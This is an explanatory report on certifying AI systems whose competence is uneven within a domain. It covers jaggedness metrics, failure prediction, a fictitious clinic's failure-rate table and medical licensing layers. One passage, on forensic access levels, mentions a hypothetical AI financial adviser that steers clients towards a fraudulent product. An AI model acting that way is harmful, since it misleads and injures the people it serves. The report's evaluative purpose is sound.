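# Certifying AI systems for tasks when their competence is uneven within a domain

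## What it means to certify an AI system for a role

Certifying an AI system means reaching a documented judgement, based on tests, that the system meets a stated standard for specified work. Hospitals, insurers, law firms and public offices face this decision whenever they consider giving an AI system part of a job. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and the one that built it is the developer. The decision is difficult for deployers because current systems tend to do most of a job very well and some of it badly. If a deployer approves the system for the whole job, it accepts the bad work too, but if it rejects the system, it loses work that the system does as well as a skilled person.

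Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A jagged system performs well on some kinds of task and poorly on others, in a pattern unlike that of a skilled person. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, described leading systems that answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Individual examples like these go out of date within months, but the pattern has lasted longer. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, point out that hiring concentrates on specialist skills because adult candidates usually share the same basic abilities. Employers assume this without noticing, but an AI system may have the specialist skill and lack one of the basic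 abilities.

Prunty and colleagues describe the deployer's scoping problem as deciding which tasks to automate, which to leave with people and which to share. They argue that predictable failure matters more for this decision than a high average score. If a clinic knows that its system fails on a certain kind of question, it can send those questions to a nurse. If the failures could occur anywhere, the clinic must either have a person check every answer, which removes most of the saving, or accept a risk that it cannot describe. On this reasoning, a weaker system with predictable failures can be the better choice. This is an argument and not an experimental result, but it explains the appeal of licensing a system for part of a role. To do that, somebody has to know beforehand which part the system can handle.

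The range of cases in which a system behaves oddly can be very narrow. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 100 synthetic cases of chronic kidney disease and asked which kidney-protecting drugs each patient was missing. Every model found more than 96% of the omissions outside the 20 cases of near-total kidney failure. In those 20 cases, the models followed the study's rule for starting one class of drug 85%, 55%, 10% and 10% of the time. Treatment guidelines make no recommendation on starting the drug at that stage, the models gave reasons for not starting it, and Yeh and colleagues warn that low agreement with the rule does not necessarily mean low safety. The prompt also included the criteria for the other two drug classes but not the rule for the disputed cases, so part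 of the contrast comes from the instructions. A hospital choosing among four models with nearly equal scores would still want to know that they would recommend different treatment for its sickest kidney patients.

### Roles, tasks and scope

A role is a job as an employer or regulator would name it, such as pharmacist or claims handler, and it includes many kinds of task. A task type is a group of cases within the role that are similar enough to test and license together. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis used a simple version of this idea in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), where language models steer a simulated robot through ten household and industrial tasks, each repeated in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Medical and office work is not divided so clearly, and deciding where one task type ends and the next begins takes considerable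 effort.

The task mix is the share of the real workload that each task type makes up. Two clinics can get different overall failure rates from the same system because their patients ask for different things.

The scope of a certificate or licence is the set of task types, users and conditions it covers. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) discusses licensing clinical AI in much the same way as clinicians. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, has published a table of the scheme, in which scope consists of approved functions, patient populations and degree of autonomy. A licence might let a system explain laboratory results to adults on its own but only draft explanations for the parents of sick children, with a clinician signing off each one.

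A serious failure is an error bad enough to count against certification. The certifier has to define it before testing begins, because afterwards it is too easy to dismiss an awkward error as minor. Medicine has ready-made scales for this. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) graded 1,600 chatbot answers by the harm they could do if a physician followed them, using the World Health Organization's categories: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Possible harm rose as kidney function fell, but it averaged only about mild even for the patients with the weakest kidneys. A certifier who counted every imperfect answer as a serious failure would therefore get a far higher failure rate from the same transcripts than one who counted only answers that could do moderate harm or worse.

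A certificate records a judgement about a system, and a deployer or regulator usually relies on one when granting a licence, which is permission to do stated work. For human workers, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics says in *Certifications and licenses* that non-governmental bodies issue certifications, while government agencies award licences, which convey legal authority to work in an occupation. An AI system can be given permission at two levels. Bressman and colleagues propose that a public board would license a system for certain functions, and each hospital's AI committee would then decide which of those functions the system may perform on its premises.

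Both documents need a claim precise enough to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as an evaluation of evidence against a claim, a scope and a set of criteria. An auditor could test the claim that the system commits a serious failure on fewer than 1% of requests from adult outpatients to renew a prescription, whereas "the system is good with patient messages" is too vague to test.

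### Who may certify

Developers, deployers, outside bodies and regulators can all certify a system for a role, but they have different goals and access to different information.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the two international standards bodies' general vocabulary for testing and certification, classifies assessors by their interest in what is being assessed. The developer of an AI system is a first party because it provides the system, and the deployer is a second party because it wants to use it. An outside body counts as a third party only if it is independent of the provider and has no user interest of its own. A consultancy that acts on the developer's behalf and under its control is therefore still a first party, and a regulator that protects consumers is a second party. ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for third parties. They call a developer's own statement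 a "declaration" and have no word for a deployer's. AI practice needs a wider sense of "certification", because the deployer is often best placed to test the system on the work in question.

Parties differ in their access to a system as well as in their interests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, discuss investigations after an incident, using the example of an AI financial adviser that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer has white-box access, which covers the model's weights (the numbers set by training), training data and configuration. The firm that deploys the adviser has grey-box access, which covers logs, prompts, the documents the system looks up and records of its tool use. An outside regulator has black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy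 (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, instead assign regulators grey-box or even white-box access, and assign black-box access to independent researchers and ordinary users.

The disagreement about regulators probably arises because the papers consider them at different moments. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a regulator who arrives after the harm and depends on the developer's cooperation, while Vadlamani and colleagues describe one who reviews documents and logs in a compliance check. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that no single actor has complete visibility.

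A deployer is better placed to certify an AI system for a task than its grey-box access suggests, because it has records of the work the system will do. A clinic's records, for example, show how many of its messages concern kidney disease, which nobody can read from the model's weights. But the deployer cannot check whether its test questions were in the training data, and it may not notice when the developer updates the model behind the same interface. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list such updates among the obstacles to reproducing results. The deployer also wants the savings from using the system, so it is hardly neutral.

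An outside body has less of a stake in the result, but someone has to give it access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that third parties are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, given how self-assessment has gone in other industries. They also report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. Their remedy includes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company provides. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but the upper two levels are not yet feasible. These audits concern a developer's safety and security practices, so a clinic could learn something about the company from a good result but almost nothing about how well the system handles kidney doses.

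*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) adds another condition, the ability to keep repeating the tests. In the twelve African evaluation projects it covers, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing power, funding and model access behind them never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and includes no business certifying a product for its own use, but a clinic that rents a model over the internet has much the same problem. It can write every test itself and still lose the ability to rerun them when the developer changes the terms.

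### The whole role or the single task type

The certifier must also choose what the verdict covers. Whole-role certification gives one verdict for the role, based on overall performance across its tasks. Per-task certification gives a separate verdict for each type of task, so a deployer can approve a system for some types and not others.

A physician's licence comes close to certifying someone for a whole role, though professions add limits of their own. Under one proposal published by Penn LDI, an AI system for a rural clinic would have to pass standardised examinations, scoring at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination. It would then work for a period while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its licence would cover less than the examination does. The system might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not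 to prescribe without a clinician.

Bressman and colleagues count more than 1,000 AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. Utah lets software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions by itself, an experiment Bressman (2026) criticises in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) extends narrow approval to people, with credentials that cover a specific AI-assisted workflow instead of the whole practitioner. A single-purpose tool does only one thing, so there is hardly any choice about what unit to certify. But when a general-purpose system can attempt every task in a role, someone has to decide how finely to divide the role when judging it.

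### An invented clinic

Suppose a clinic wants an AI system to answer its patients' messages. The clinic, the system and the numbers are fictitious, so the table can give the true failure rates, where a real tester would have only estimates. A serious failure here is a reply that could cause moderate harm or worse if the patient acted on it. The clinic will accept a serious-failure rate of up to 1%.

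| Task type | Share of messages | True serious-failure rate | Serious failures per 100,000 messages | Share of all serious failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Renewing prescriptions | 50% | 0.2% | 100 | 13% |
| Appointments and forms | 25% | 0.1% | 25 | 3% |
| Explaining laboratory results | 15% | 0.5% | 75 | 10% |
| Checking drug interactions | 8% | 2% | 160 | 21% |
| Adjusting doses for kidney disease | 2% | 20% | 400 | 53% |
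| All messages | 100% | 0.76% | 760 | 100% |

The overall rate is the average of the five rates, each weighted by its task type's share of the messages:

0.50 × 0.2% + 0.25 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 0.5% + 0.08 × 2% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.76%

The system passes if the limit is a 1% rate of serious failures across the whole role. But it fails seriously on one in five kidney-dosing messages, which are 2% of the traffic and produce over half of all serious failures. If the clinic applied the 1% limit to each task type, kidney dosing would fail, and so would drug interactions, which have a serious failure rate of 2%. The other three task types would pass.

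The system could fail on almost one kidney-dosing message in three and still pass. The other task types add 0.36 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which leaves 0.64 points below the 1% limit. Kidney dosing makes up 2% of the messages, so it would use up those 0.64 points only if the system failed on 32% of them. The result also depends on who the patients are. If kidney dosing made up 3.3% of the messages and the other task types kept their relative proportions, the same system with the same five failure rates would go over the limit.

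The 20% doesn't come from measuring any product, but kidney dosing is a plausible weak spot. In mid-2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (*User Beware*, 2026) gave six freely available chatbots three cases of kidney failure in critically ill patients and compared the chatbots' doses with their own reading of the literature. Agreement averaged 63%, ranging from 28% for the worst chatbot to 94% for the best, and the same person could get a very different dose by repeating the question. Those cases are much harder than a clinic's usual messages, experts often give a range for them instead of one dose, and the models are now more than a year old. The newer models tested by Yeh and colleagues were nearly perfect on most of that study's kidney cases, though they were given most of the criteria. A clinic can't learn from published studies whether the system it is about to buy has this weakness,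 so it has to test the system.

### The steps of certification

ISO/IEC describe a general order for any product, from sampling and testing through review, decision and formal statement to surveillance. For an AI system with uneven competence, the work runs as follows:

1. Measure how uneven the system is, and how well anyone can predict where it will fail.
2. Divide the role into task types that somebody can test, with the limits that professions place on their own members as a model.
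3. Test the system under conditions close to actual use. This includes elicitation, the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings under which the system shows what it can do.
4. Work out how many test cases the certificate needs, using the upper bound: the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence.
5. Choose between one certificate for the role and one for each task type.
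6. Keep the system within its scope, with a handover to a person whenever a case falls outside it.
7. Monitor the system in use, test it again after updates, and suspend or withdraw the certificate when the system no longer meets the standard. ISO/IEC allow a suspension to cover only part of the scope, so the clinic could stop the kidney dosing and leave the appointments running.

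## How uneven competence is measured and how well it can be predicted

A clinic could look for a system's weaknesses by testing it thoroughly on every kind of task, which is expensive, or by testing it on some and inferring how well it does on the rest. Inference is safe only if the unevenness follows a measurable, predictable pattern. Research since 2023 suggests that people predict it badly and that statistical methods do better, but not yet well enough to replace testing.

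### Jaggedness profiles and the index J

Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026) that people discussed jaggedness widely but did not measure it. They proposed a method that starts from human performance, because raw scores of 90% on one test and 50% on another may only mean that everyone finds the second test harder. People have uneven skills too, so Morris and colleagues count a system as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern.

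For each task, they take the system's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the system beats or trails the average person. They then clip it at a limit C, for example 3:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

With C at 3, anything above +3 counts as +3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Without clipping, a single task at which the system far outdoes every human would swamp the others. The list of clipped z-scores is the system's jaggedness profile, and the jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of that list:

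J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the average of the clipped scores. J is zero when the system is the same distance from the human average on every task, however good or bad it is.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. On the 2025 AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition for strong school students, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = +1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, which gives a z-score of −1.02. The two z-scores average 0.49, and each lies about 1.5 from that average, so J is 1.50.

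| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model looks much smoother, but the example is only an illustration, and the choice of tests explains part of the drop. A perfect AIME paper gives a z-score of 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room to improve in mathematics and a lot in visual puzzles. A model with full marks on both tests would still have a J of 0.47, because the human averages and spreads differ. The two human groups also differ, since Morris and colleagues treat the mathematics entrants as experts but not the people who solved the puzzles.

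J also leaves out most of what a certifier needs. Suppose the invented clinic compared its system with its own nurses, and the z-scores were +1 on four task types and −2 on the fifth. J would be 1.2, whether the weak task was booking appointments or adjusting doses for kidney disease. A system that scored −1 on four task types and +2 on the fifth would also have a J of 1.2, though no clinic would want it. J gives every task type the same weight, regardless of its share of the messages or how much harm its errors do. J also depends on how the role is divided into task types. If the clinic split appointments into three task types, all at +1, J would fall to 1.05 even though the system had not changed.

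So a certifier should ask for the profile. J is more useful for comparing successive versions of a system on a fixed set of tasks, the other use Morris and colleagues propose.

Someone still has to decide which tasks go into the profile. Morris and colleagues discuss profiles based on cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, on practical skills such as coding and writing, and on what people use AI for. A list of ten to twenty cognitive abilities is short enough to publish with a model, but they acknowledge that a strong score on one ability may not carry over to real work. Lists of practical skills are closer to what a deployer wants to know, but they can be enormous. One European catalogue has about 14,000 skills. A clinic has an easier task than a developer because it only needs to profile its own work.

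The human reference group also affects the result. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to standardise that group by estimating what share of the world's population would answer each test question correctly. It starts with the people who took the test and uses a language model to adjust for how they differ from everyone else. Comparison with the world's population suits claims about "human-level" AI, but for a licence the natural comparison is with the staff who would otherwise do the work.

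### Why users meet the weak spots so often

A profile treats each task type as uniform, but performance can also vary between requests that look nearly the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a mathematical account of this variation and of why a system can feel worse in use than its average score suggests.

Gans, an economist, places every possible task on a line, with similar tasks close together. At scattered "knowledge points" the system has the right answer. Between two of these points it has to interpolate, which means estimating an answer from the known ones on either side. He models the correct answers as Brownian motion, a random path on which two answers are likely to differ more the further apart the tasks are. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at distance d from one end is:

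d × (X − d) / X

The error is zero at the knowledge points, peaks at X/4 in the middle of the gap, and averages X/6 over the whole gap. Longer gaps therefore do more damage, because they contain more tasks and the system's answers to those tasks are worse on average.

He compares the system to a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 metres and 8 metres apart. An engineer who lists the spans gets an average of 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who can tolerate an average span of 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the engineer's average but should reject it based on the walker's.

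In the full model, the knowledge points are randomly distributed as a Poisson process with density λ. The average gap between them is 1/λ, but the gap containing a given task has an average length of 2/λ, because longer gaps contain more tasks. Expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the figure implied by the average gap. A user who cannot tell the gaps from the safe stretches should adopt the system only if they can tolerate an error that large. In the model, a user who can tell them apart always gets some value from using the system only on the safe stretches, even when using it on every task would do more harm than good. This is the economic case for a partial licence, and it depends on somebody being able to find the gaps.

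The doubling depends on tasks arriving evenly along the line, but the invented clinic gets far more prescription renewals than questions about kidney doses. If the developer's training data also favoured common requests, patients would run into the gaps less often than Gans's walker does. Gans also considers benchmarks with a different mix of tasks from the workplace, which matters when choosing between one certificate and several.

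He claims that scaling, meaning more data, computing power and engineering, raises quality without removing the unevenness. Adding a support in the middle of each span turns spans of 2 and 8 metres into spans of 1 and 4. The engineer's average halves to 2.5 metres and the walker's to 3.4, so the walker's is still 36% higher. With randomly placed knowledge points, the standard deviation of the gaps always equals their average, however many points there are.

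This conclusion follows from the assumption that new knowledge arrives in the same pattern as the old. Suppose the builder put both new supports under the 8-metre span. There would be one span of 2 metres and three of about 2.7, so the engineer's average would again be 2.5 metres, and the walker's would be 2.53. The same amount of material would remove nearly all the unevenness. Developers do choose what to train on, and Gans treats filling in long gaps as a separate kind of improvement from scaling. His model shows how unevenness can survive scaling, but whether it does in practice is an empirical question.

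Some evidence for Gans's view comes from long tasks. If a system completes each step of a task with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Under that rule, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is always about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Better models increase both lengths by the same factor. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that recent frontier models have improved this way, through proportional cuts in the error rate per step. Gans describes this kind of progress, but the evidence concerns the length of tasks rather than their subject.

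### Guessing the weak tasks from the strong ones

Most people who use an AI system for work never see a profile of its competence, so they try it on a few tasks and form an opinion. The best-known evidence on how this can go wrong is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), first released as a working paper in 2023 and published in a journal in March 2026. It reports an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Of these, 385 got 18 tasks about inventing and launching a new shoe, and the other 373 got a business case in which they had to reconcile spreadsheet data with interviews. Within each group, some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

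| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shoe tasks: quality, graded from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Business case: correct answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: graded coherence of the answer | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

GPT-4 made the consultants better and faster at the shoe tasks. On the business case, it made their answers more coherent but more often wrong, so a partner reading their reports would have misjudged which ones to trust. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that GPT-4 handled the surface numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and that consultants tended to follow it to the wrong conclusion. The introduction to prompting did not help. The group that received it did worst, though the difference between the two AI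 groups is small enough to be chance.

The experiment provides less evidence about how common such misleading tasks are, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the tasks beforehand and picked a business case that GPT-4 could not handle without human guidance. They also measured people working with AI, so the drop in accuracy reflects misplaced trust as well as the model's limits. Experienced professionals working on familiar kinds of task did not notice when they had moved from one the system could do to one it could not, and this finding probably still applies even though the GPT-4 of April 2023 is long obsolete.

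*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people predict a language model's performance. People recruited online estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects including mathematics, law and moral reasoning, and the survey produced 18,972 examples. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict them fairly well from the text of the questions.

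People's guesses about what a system can do matter because they determine which tasks it gets. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. But a user who sees it solve multivariable calculus problems may reasonably give it all three kinds of problem. If the three kinds come up equally often, it gets a third of the problems wrong, while the weaker model, used only for arithmetic, makes no mistakes.

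Vafa and colleagues then simulated this for eight real models, using their predictor to stand in for human beliefs, and scored how well those beliefs matched each model's performance. For users willing to deploy a model when they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569. For users who demanded 99% confidence, it came last, with 0.379. The evidence for this second result, which is often the one people remember, is weak. The best of the eight models scored only 0.392 at the 99% level, the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the simulation did not include people deciding about a model they had used for weeks. The survey gives stronger evidence that people generalise in consistent ways than that better models are more dangerous.

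A clinic manager certifying a system can learn something about how it handles prescriptions by reading fifty excellent replies about them, but should not infer from those replies that it can handle kidney doses.

Licensing a system only for easy tasks is not a reliable alternative, because systems sometimes fail on easy tasks too. In their preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) pointed to models that could solve extremely hard college-level mathematics but struggled with some basic arithmetic. The example is dated, but the problem is general, because human judgments of difficulty are the wrong scale if a system has trouble with different tasks than people do.

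### Predicting success case by case

In the published version of that work, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to build a better scale by breaking difficulty down into 18 demands that a question can make. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention, and understanding what other people think. Five are areas of knowledge. The last two are how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. The amount of material matters because ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, even though no single addition is harder. Each demand has a written rubric with levels from 0 to 5 and above.

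Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, covering 63 tasks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. They then ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted how each model's success rate fell as the level of each demand rose. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning will therefore fail about half of the level-4 questions, so the score doesn't mean it can be trusted with them.

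Abilities and demands are measured in the same units, so comparing them can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. One small model from DeepSeek scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that were all meant to test reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. On these scales, typical questions in the benchmark with the highest score demanded 2 or less, while those in the benchmark with the lowest score demanded 4 and sometimes 5. Another of the four, a set of graduate-level science questions, required easier reasoning than the lowest-scoring benchmark but also scientific knowledge that the model lacked.

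For each AI system, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict the probability that the system would answer a given question correctly. The model used the question's demand levels and a measure of how easy the question was to guess. They report how well the model separates successes from failures as an AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

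| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same kinds as in training | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

The calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted and the actual success rate. A benchmark average gives every question the same probability of success, so its AUROC is 0.5. The predictor also performed better on new material than two alternatives based on the question's text, one of which was a fine-tuned language model that took 300 hours of computing per system to train.

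This is good evidence that the pattern of failures is partly predictable, even on tasks new to the predictor. But the predictions are not yet good enough to certify anything. The calibration error of 4 percentage points on unfamiliar material is four times the clinic's 1% limit on serious failures. The questions were text-only benchmark items, few reached the top level of the scales, and the most accurate system tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the scales will need extending as AI improves.

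At the invented clinic, a predictor with this accuracy (an AUROC of 0.83) could flag about three-quarters of the replies that would be serious failures and a quarter of the acceptable ones. The system produces 760 serious failures in 100,000 messages. The predictor would flag 570 of them along with 24,810 acceptable replies, so staff would have to check 25,380 messages. If the clinic knew instead which task types were weak, it could send all its kidney-dosing and drug-interaction messages to staff. Those 10,000 messages contain 560 of the serious failures, so staff would cover almost as many failures while checking less than half as many messages.

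The comparison favors sorting by task type because the clinic's invented failure rates differ sharply between types. In a real role, failures might be spread more evenly, and a case-by-case predictor could then find risks that occur across task types, such as unusually long or strange messages. But a clinic that has to choose where to put its effort should probably begin by testing its task types, and a predictor can help it decide which ones to test most thoroughly.

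### Why competence is uneven

A certifier could also use the causes of unevenness to predict where a system is weak. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, which summarises a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) based on expert interviews, describes one likely cause. Developers can train systems more effectively on tasks whose answers are easy to check. When a computer can verify a solution, as in mathematics and much of coding, it can supply a reliable reward signal and the system improves quickly. Strategic decisions and much clinical advice are harder to train on, because their results arrive late and are difficult to trace to any one choice. If this explanation is right, a deployer should be most suspicious of the parts of a role where even people are slow to learn whether they were right.

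*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) puts a similar idea in general mathematical form. Because developers have limited data, computing power and time, training focuses on some capabilities more than others, and the more concentrated that focus is, the more unequal the gains must be. This theory does not identify which capabilities are neglected in any actual product.

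Weaknesses may also pass from one skill to another. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a network had to predict the category of the next board in a sequence, a task simple enough to analyze in parts. The right prediction depended on a sum calculated from the current board and on information carried over from earlier ones. The network learned to calculate some sums better than others, and this accounted for part, but not all, of its uneven performance on the final prediction. The experiment does not show that large language models behave similarly, but if they do, task types that share a step may fail together. For example, a system that misreads kidney function might get both the explanation of a laboratory result and the drug dose wrong, so a clinic that found one of these weaknesses would have a reason to look for the other.

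### Whether the unevenness is shrinking

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but say it could be temporary because a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked. Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views.

Gains have been broad. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested models on 615 questions from business school cases in 18 disciplines, with a language model grading the answers against instructors' solutions. Scores within OpenAI's family of models rose by about 23 percentage points in two years, to 87.2% for GPT-5.4, and the gains were not confined to quantitative questions. Fewer than 7% of the questions were too hard for all three of the leading models tested. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models solved more tasks on all six of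 its benchmarks. On four of them, the gains were concentrated among the harder tasks; a benchmark of health questions was one of the two exceptions. This concentration could mean that weak areas were catching up, but it would also occur if the easy tasks were already solved and only hard ones remained.

Patel and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 met every requirement of the instructor's solution on only 47.6% of the questions, so high average scores often reflected good but incomplete answers. Scores differed far more between disciplines than between numerical and non-numerical questions, or between subjective and objective ones. The three models, each from a different company, did worse in the same disciplines. Switching suppliers may therefore not fix a weakness that a deployer discovers. The 7% figure is also less reassuring for deployers because it is based on the best of three models,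 and they will usually buy only one.

Very large gaps in competence also remained in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting faces or connected shapes. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well at reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. Developers have since released newer models, and results like these can change quickly.

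Selection effects in tests of this kind make any trend hard to read. Gemini's weak spot in the worked example was ARC-AGI-1, where it went from well below the human average to above it in one generation. Meanwhile, researchers had introduced a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that some people could solve essentially every one, while leading systems scored under 5% when it came out in 2025. Test designers look for what AI cannot do, so new tests will show large gaps for as long as such gaps exist. Old tests have the opposite bias, because models reach full marks on them and the measured differences disappear. A fair measurement of the trend would follow a fixed and representative set of work tasks over several generations of models, with enough room at the top of the scale. The comparison of Gemini models covers only two tasks and falls far short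 of this standard.

The disagreement is also partly about whether "shrinking" refers to relative or absolute differences in failure rates. Suppose every failure rate in the clinic's table fell by a factor of ten. In relative terms, the system would be just as uneven, as Gans predicts, and kidney dosing would still cause over half of the serious failures. In absolute terms, the gap between its best and worst task types would fall from almost 20 percentage points to about 2. A licence with a fixed limit depends on absolute rates, so drug interactions would pass the clinic's 1% limit after dropping from 2% to 0.2%, while kidney dosing would still fail at 2%.

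## How professions limit what a licensed person may do

In the United States, a physician who completes the required training receives a general licence to practise medicine, despite being tested on only a small fraction of what it allows. To deal with uneven competence, medicine adds narrower permissions under this licence, set by state law, written agreements between clinicians, hospitals, and supervisors who trust trainees with one task at a time. A deployer of AI systems can copy these layers, but they depend on assumptions about people that may not hold for software.

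### One procedure, four layers

In a colonoscopy, a clinician passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for cancer and remove growths called polyps. The rules for the procedure differ at each layer of permission.

A profession's statutory scope of practice is the range of work that state law allows its members to do. For physicians, it is nearly unlimited. A fully licensed psychiatrist could perform a colonoscopy without exceeding the licence, but would risk a malpractice suit or a disciplinary case and would struggle to find a hospital that allowed it.

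State law is stricter with nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training in diagnosis and treatment, and with physician assistants, who train to practise medicine alongside physicians. More than half of the states let nurse practitioners work without a physician's involvement. In the others, they need a collaboration or supervision agreement, which may list the conditions they can treat, the drugs they can prescribe, how many charts the physician will review and when they must ask for help. Physician assistants usually work under a similar agreement. A gastroenterologist might let an assistant examine patients before a colonoscopy and explain the results afterwards, but perform the procedure personally. Some hospitals have trained nurse practitioners to perform colonoscopies. Unlike a statute, an agreement can take into account what the physician has seen the other clinician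 do.

Hospital privileges are a hospital's permission to perform particular procedures on its premises. A committee reviews the applicant's training, how many procedures they have done and, ideally, how those procedures turned out. Some hospitals grant a core bundle of everything a specialist in the field normally does. In gastroenterology, this would usually include colonoscopy and the removal of ordinary polyps, while removing very large ones might need a special privilege. Other hospitals use an itemised list, so the applicant has to request diagnostic colonoscopy, polyp removal and stent placement separately, with evidence of experience in each. Granting a bundle saves paperwork, but the committee has to assume that someone who can do most of the procedures can do all of them. An itemised list removes the need for that assumption, but it can grow so long that the committee checks few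 of the items carefully.

The last layer applies to people still in training. In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate introduced the entrustable professional activity, a unit of work that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee has earned enough trust. A routine screening colonoscopy is one example. On the usual five-level scale, the trainee first watches, then performs the procedure with the supervisor in the room, then with the supervisor nearby, then alone, and finally supervises others. Trust depends on the situation as well as the person. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, point out that a student may be trusted to take a history in one situation and need close supervision in another. Likewise, a trainee who does routine colonoscopies alone might need the supervisor back in the room for a patient with a badly inflamed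 bowel.

### Whether the finer layers improve outcomes

The evidence on these limits is thin, and the strongest of it concerns supervision agreements. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) compared states with different rules for nurse practitioners. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%, with no visible effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums. These measures are insensitive (few infant deaths, for example, depend on who performs a check-up), so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

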